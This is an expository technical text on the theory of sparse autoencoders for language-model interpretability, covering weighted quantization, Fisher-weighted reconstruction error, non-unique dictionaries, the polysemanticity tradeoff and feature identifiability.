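Ignoring M(x) can greatly increase the weighted error. The cells of an unweighted codebook are about equally wide in all directions, so their weighted error is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the sensitivities. With the best-shaped cells, it is proportional to the geometric mean, which is never larger. If half the directions have a sensitivity of 100 and half have a sensitivity of 1, the arithmetic mean is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. The unweighted codebook then has about five times the weighted error, and at d = 20 it would need about ten million times as many codewords to reach the same error. *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing* (2008) studies a related problem, in which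 each coordinate has its own quantizer and only a function of all the coordinates matters. Designing the quantizers for that function can improve performance even when the coordinates are independent.

### Shorter indices for common codewords

The formula for λ(x) assumes that every index has the same length. Linder, Zamir and Zeger instead use entropy coding, which gives common codewords shorter indices. Their method applies a smooth map to the input, rounds the result to the nearest point of a lattice, and then reverses the map. The best map makes ordinary distances between mapped points match the weighted distances between the original points. This map therefore depends on M(x) but not on the density of the data, and the codeword density is proportional to √det M(x).

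The difference is large in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, where the sensitivity is 100 times as high in every direction, entropy coding makes cells a tenth as wide, while indices of equal length make them only 19% narrower. But the ideal map may not exist, for the same reason that no flat map of the Earth preserves all distances. Linder and colleagues show that it exists if the distortion is a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate.

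In a companion paper, Linder and Zamir (1999) give a formula for the number of bits needed at small distortions. It implies that making the output 100 times as sensitive in one direction adds 3.3 bits per input, whatever the data distribution.

A codebook that is optimal for one kind of data can also perform poorly on another. Li and colleagues analyse codebooks designed for one density and used on another. According to Linder and colleagues' summary of the result, the extra distortion in decibels is proportional, in high dimensions, to the KL divergence between the two densities. At d = 20, a divergence of 10 bits roughly doubles the error, the same increase as from keeping only one in a thousand codewords. A low average error on general text may therefore be a poor guide to the error on an unusual kind of text.

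### Zador's theorem for Bregman divergences

KL divergence belongs to a family called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex function F and measures the gap at x between F and its tangent at c:

F(x) − F(c) − ∇F(c) · (x − c).

Choosing F(x) = ‖x‖² gives the squared error, and F(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ gives the KL divergence. These measures generally are not symmetric and do not satisfy the triangle inequality. But the best codeword for a cell is still the mean of its data, so Lloyd's algorithm changes only in the step that assigns points to codewords.

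Liu and Belkin's *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* described how the error falls and where the codewords go when the codebook is large. Boutoille and Pagès, who regard that treatment as informal, proved a version of Zador's theorem in April 2026. The limit is the weighted formula above, with M(x) equal to half the Hessian of F. They also state the theorem for a general continuous M(x), but omit the proof because it is so similar to the first.

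For KL divergence, the theorem requires data that stay a fixed distance away from zero. The second derivative of x log x is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. With uniform data on a line, the codewords are therefore ten times as dense near 0.001 as near 1. Boutoille and Pagès leave open what happens when the data reach zero. Behavior near zero matters for language models because they give most tokens a probability close to zero.

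The theorem also applies to a codebook of probability distributions, but an SAE reconstructs activations. So to measure how an activation error affects the output, we need a matrix M(x) that includes the layers between the activations and the output.

### How SAE errors affect a model's predictions

Zaher and colleagues describe such a matrix for language models. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, and let π be the vector of predicted probabilities. The Fisher information matrix is

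G = Jᵀ (diag(π) − ππᵀ) J,

and a small error e changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about ½eᵀGe. Errors in directions that J maps to zero have no effect on this prediction. They may still affect predictions for later tokens, which can draw on the same activation through attention.

Standard SAEs minimize ‖e‖² instead. Zaher and colleagues call this an "objective-metric mismatch". They do not compute G in their experiments, but they cite earlier evidence that the mismatch matters. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times as much as a random error of the same length, and the ratio varies by layer.

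A ratio of this size does not require anything unusual about SAEs. A random error spreads evenly over all m directions, most of which may hardly affect the output. Suppose m is 2,304 and the output depends equally on 200 directions and not at all on the others. On average, only 9% of a random error's squared length lies in those directions, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within them does 11.5 times as much harm. SAE errors might lie there simply because activations vary mostly in directions that the network uses. Random errors with the same covariance as the activations would be a fairer comparison.

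One remedy is to train the SAE by running the rest of the network on its reconstruction and penalizing the change in the network's predictions. Weighted quantization theory predicts a large benefit if the sensitivities are very unequal. As a side effect, it predicts that the dictionary will omit features in the activation that have little influence on the output. These predictions are approximate because they assume small errors, while many SAEs leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained.

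Tang and colleagues describe transcoders as having the same form as SAEs but learning to predict the output of a network component, such as a multilayer perceptron block, from its input. A transcoder's loss therefore reflects what that component computes, but not how later layers use the result.

### Different atoms with the same error

Weighting the error still does not identify the right atoms. For example, eight codewords might be evenly spaced on a circle with evenly spread data. Rotating them all by 22.5° moves each one halfway to the next without changing the error, so neither set is more correct than the other.

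In high dimensions, random codewords are nearly optimal, so even without symmetry, two large codebooks can share no codewords and still be almost equally good.

Dictionaries have the same problem even with zero error. Suppose every activation is a non-negative combination of two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two atoms pointing at −10° and 100° can represent every activation exactly with non-negative coefficients, and a one-pass ReLU encoder can compute those coefficients, even though neither atom is a feature. The correct dictionary's only advantage is sparsity. When one feature is present, it needs one active atom instead of two.

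Tang and colleagues prove a more general result about features that almost always occur alone. Zero loss requires the SAE to reproduce each feature's direction, which gives one vector equation per feature. With more atoms than features, these equations have many solutions. In an example with four features, a trained SAE had almost zero loss even though none of its atoms matched a feature.

A dictionary of the true features may have a higher loss than a wrong dictionary. If the encoder and decoder both use the true directions, overlap between features causes small errors. Tang and colleagues bound this loss by a quantity proportional to the square of the largest overlap, whereas some other solutions have zero loss.

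Training runs do produce different atoms. In the text-embedding SAEs of Peng and colleagues, only 54% matched between two random seeds. Rotated tilings of low-dimensional manifolds are unlikely to explain most of the missing matches, at least if a match means a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. If two sets of four evenly spaced atoms lie on the same circle, each atom is within 45° of one in the other set, which gives a similarity of at least 0.707. Finer tilings match even more closely. In a 20-dimensional subspace, however, 40 atoms, two pointing in opposite directions along each of 20 perpendicular axes, can represent every point exactly, and so can any rotation of them. After a random rotation, an atom's best match has a similarity of only about 0.5. Other atoms may lack a match because one run learned a rare feature or a combination of features that the other did not.

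### The cost of one concept per atom

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello study the relation between error, sparsity and meaning in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. An atom is polysemantic if it mixes several concepts. To measure this, they assume that the true concept directions are known, and define a dictionary's polysemanticity as the average over its atoms of

1 − (largest squared cosine similarity between the atom and any concept).

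This measure is 0 if every atom lies along a concept's direction. An atom halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores ½. The measure does not detect duplicate atoms or missing concepts, so a dictionary can score 0 and still be poor. It has no meaning for data spread evenly around a circle, because no direction is special.

The main results use a simple model in which concepts are perpendicular and either absent or present with strength 1. The SAE has no offsets, and its atoms and reconstructions are plain sums of concepts, so it cannot use half of an atom. The rate R is the average number of active atoms, and D is the squared error.

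If every atom represents one concept, then

D + R = average number of concepts present.

The best codes for a single-concept dictionary never activate an atom for an absent concept. Each present concept either activates its atom, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. These codes can therefore reduce the squared error only by increasing the rate by the same amount.

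Atoms that combine concepts can do better. Suppose A and B occur together on 30% of inputs, C alone on 20%, A alone on 5% and B alone on 5%, and the other 40% have no concepts. The average input then has 0.9 concepts. The table compares two-atom dictionaries.

| Atoms | Error (D) | Active atoms (R) | D + R | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A; C | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
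| A and B combined; C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The dictionary with a combined atom has the lowest error and the fewest active atoms. Training on reconstruction and sparsity would favour it, even though one of its atoms represents more than one concept.

Limiting polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable combination of error and rate. This holds without the simplifying assumptions, because restricting a set cannot improve its best member. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the penalty. Suppose the best SAE with at most k active atoms is polysemantic, and no single-concept SAE with the same limit can match its error. A single-concept SAE that does match it must then have a rate of at least the average number of concepts minus δ, where δ is the largest error that any such SAE can have. The assumptions already imply that the rate must exceed k, so the theorem adds only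 the specific bound.

Mencattini and colleagues emphasize that the penalty depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation, and they give an example in which uncorrelated concepts favour a combined atom. This can happen when concepts are common. If A and B are independent and each is present on 80% of inputs, exactly one of them is present on 32%. With two atoms, combining A and B to make room for C then reduces the error if C is present on more than 32% of inputs.

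The distinction matters much less for rare concepts. If C is no more common than A or B, giving C its own atom in this way reduces the error only if A and B each occur with the other more than half the time. Rare concepts that meet this condition are strongly correlated.

The theory also applies mainly to narrow dictionaries. A dictionary with one atom for each concept has zero error if k, the number of active atoms, is unlimited. Atoms that combine concepts can then only reduce the number of active atoms, and they lose some of that advantage if we measure description length in bits instead of counting active atoms.

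In a test with 20 concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on polysemanticity led to higher error or more active atoms, as predicted. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off does not depend on the concept directions being perpendicular.

### Testing measures of interpretability

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so researchers use indirect measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these measures on SAEs for Gemma. They compared pairs in which the first SAE had no more active atoms and no more error than the second, and was strictly lower on at least one. According to their theory, a valid measure should rate the first SAE as at least as polysemantic as the second. Random ordering would get half of the pairs wrong.

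AutoInterp, which uses a language model to judge the atoms, ordered 89% of the pairs the wrong way for TopK SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few atoms can detect a known property, misordered the fewest TopK pairs, 35%, but misordered 71% of the ReLU pairs. Only a measure of feature splitting did better than chance on both types of SAE, misordering 44% of the TopK pairs and 41% of the ReLU pairs.

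This is weak evidence against AutoInterp. The theorem compares the lowest polysemanticity achievable under two sets of limits, and a particular SAE may be far from that minimum. An SAE with more active atoms and higher error than another may just be badly trained. It could then also have more mixed atoms, and a perfectly accurate measure would fail the test.

### When sparse features can be identified

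Sparsity can determine the right atoms when reconstruction error alone cannot. Suppose each input has exactly one of N features active, with varying strength. The data then lie on N lines through the origin. A dictionary of N atoms that uses one atom per input (k = 1) can have zero error only if it has one atom along each line, so the atoms are unique apart from their order, sign and length.

When two features are active at a time, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of features. If feature A sometimes occurs with B and sometimes with C, the two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of A. If A and B always occur together, different pairs of atoms can represent their plane equally well, each using two active atoms. Co-occurrence therefore makes features harder to identify, and it also makes combined atoms more efficient.

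Each input must also have only one sparse code. Suppose an input had two different codes, each with at most k atoms of length 1. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that cancels to zero. The atom with the largest coefficient could be cancelled only by the other 2k − 1, each of which contributes at most μ times that coefficient, where μ is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms. This is impossible if

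μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The subspace recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues uses the same inequality, with the dimension of the hull, q, in place of k.

For k = 32, the inequality requires μ to be below 0.016. The Welch bound implies that among any 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, at least one pair has an inner product of 0.019 or more, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition with 32 active atoms. Even a perfectly spread dictionary could meet it only up to k = 26, and random atoms, whose largest inner product is about 0.12, only up to k = 4.

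These worst-case guarantees cover every possible combination of atoms. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, allow many more active atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues base their estimate on the rough formula k ln(N/k), which gives about 200 dimensions for k = 32 and N = 16,384. The activations have more than ten times that many, although the formula leaves out constants.

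In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) combine such results with a theory of what networks learn. They argue that a network trained for classification represents the features behind its data up to a linear transformation. This requires that every feature matters for the task, that no information about the features is lost, and that training reaches the best solution. If the features are also sparse enough, sparse coding can recover them up to their order.

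They also tested whether representations add. In an image model, the representation of a picture showing an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of the representations for separate pictures of each. The effect was statistically significant over ten examples and did not appear when they added the pictures' pixels instead. This supports the linearity assumption, but ten examples are too few to show how widely it holds.

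The uniqueness results describe the best solution, but SAE training may not find it, and did not in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on artificial data. Tang and colleagues propose "feature anchoring", which requires knowing some of the features in advance and fixes some of the learned directions to them. It improved recovery on artificial data and on real neural representations.

Curved features limit what any identifiability theorem can guarantee. If a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle, the data determine the circle's plane but no particular pair of axes within it. Two SAEs can therefore learn different atoms and both recover the plane correctly.
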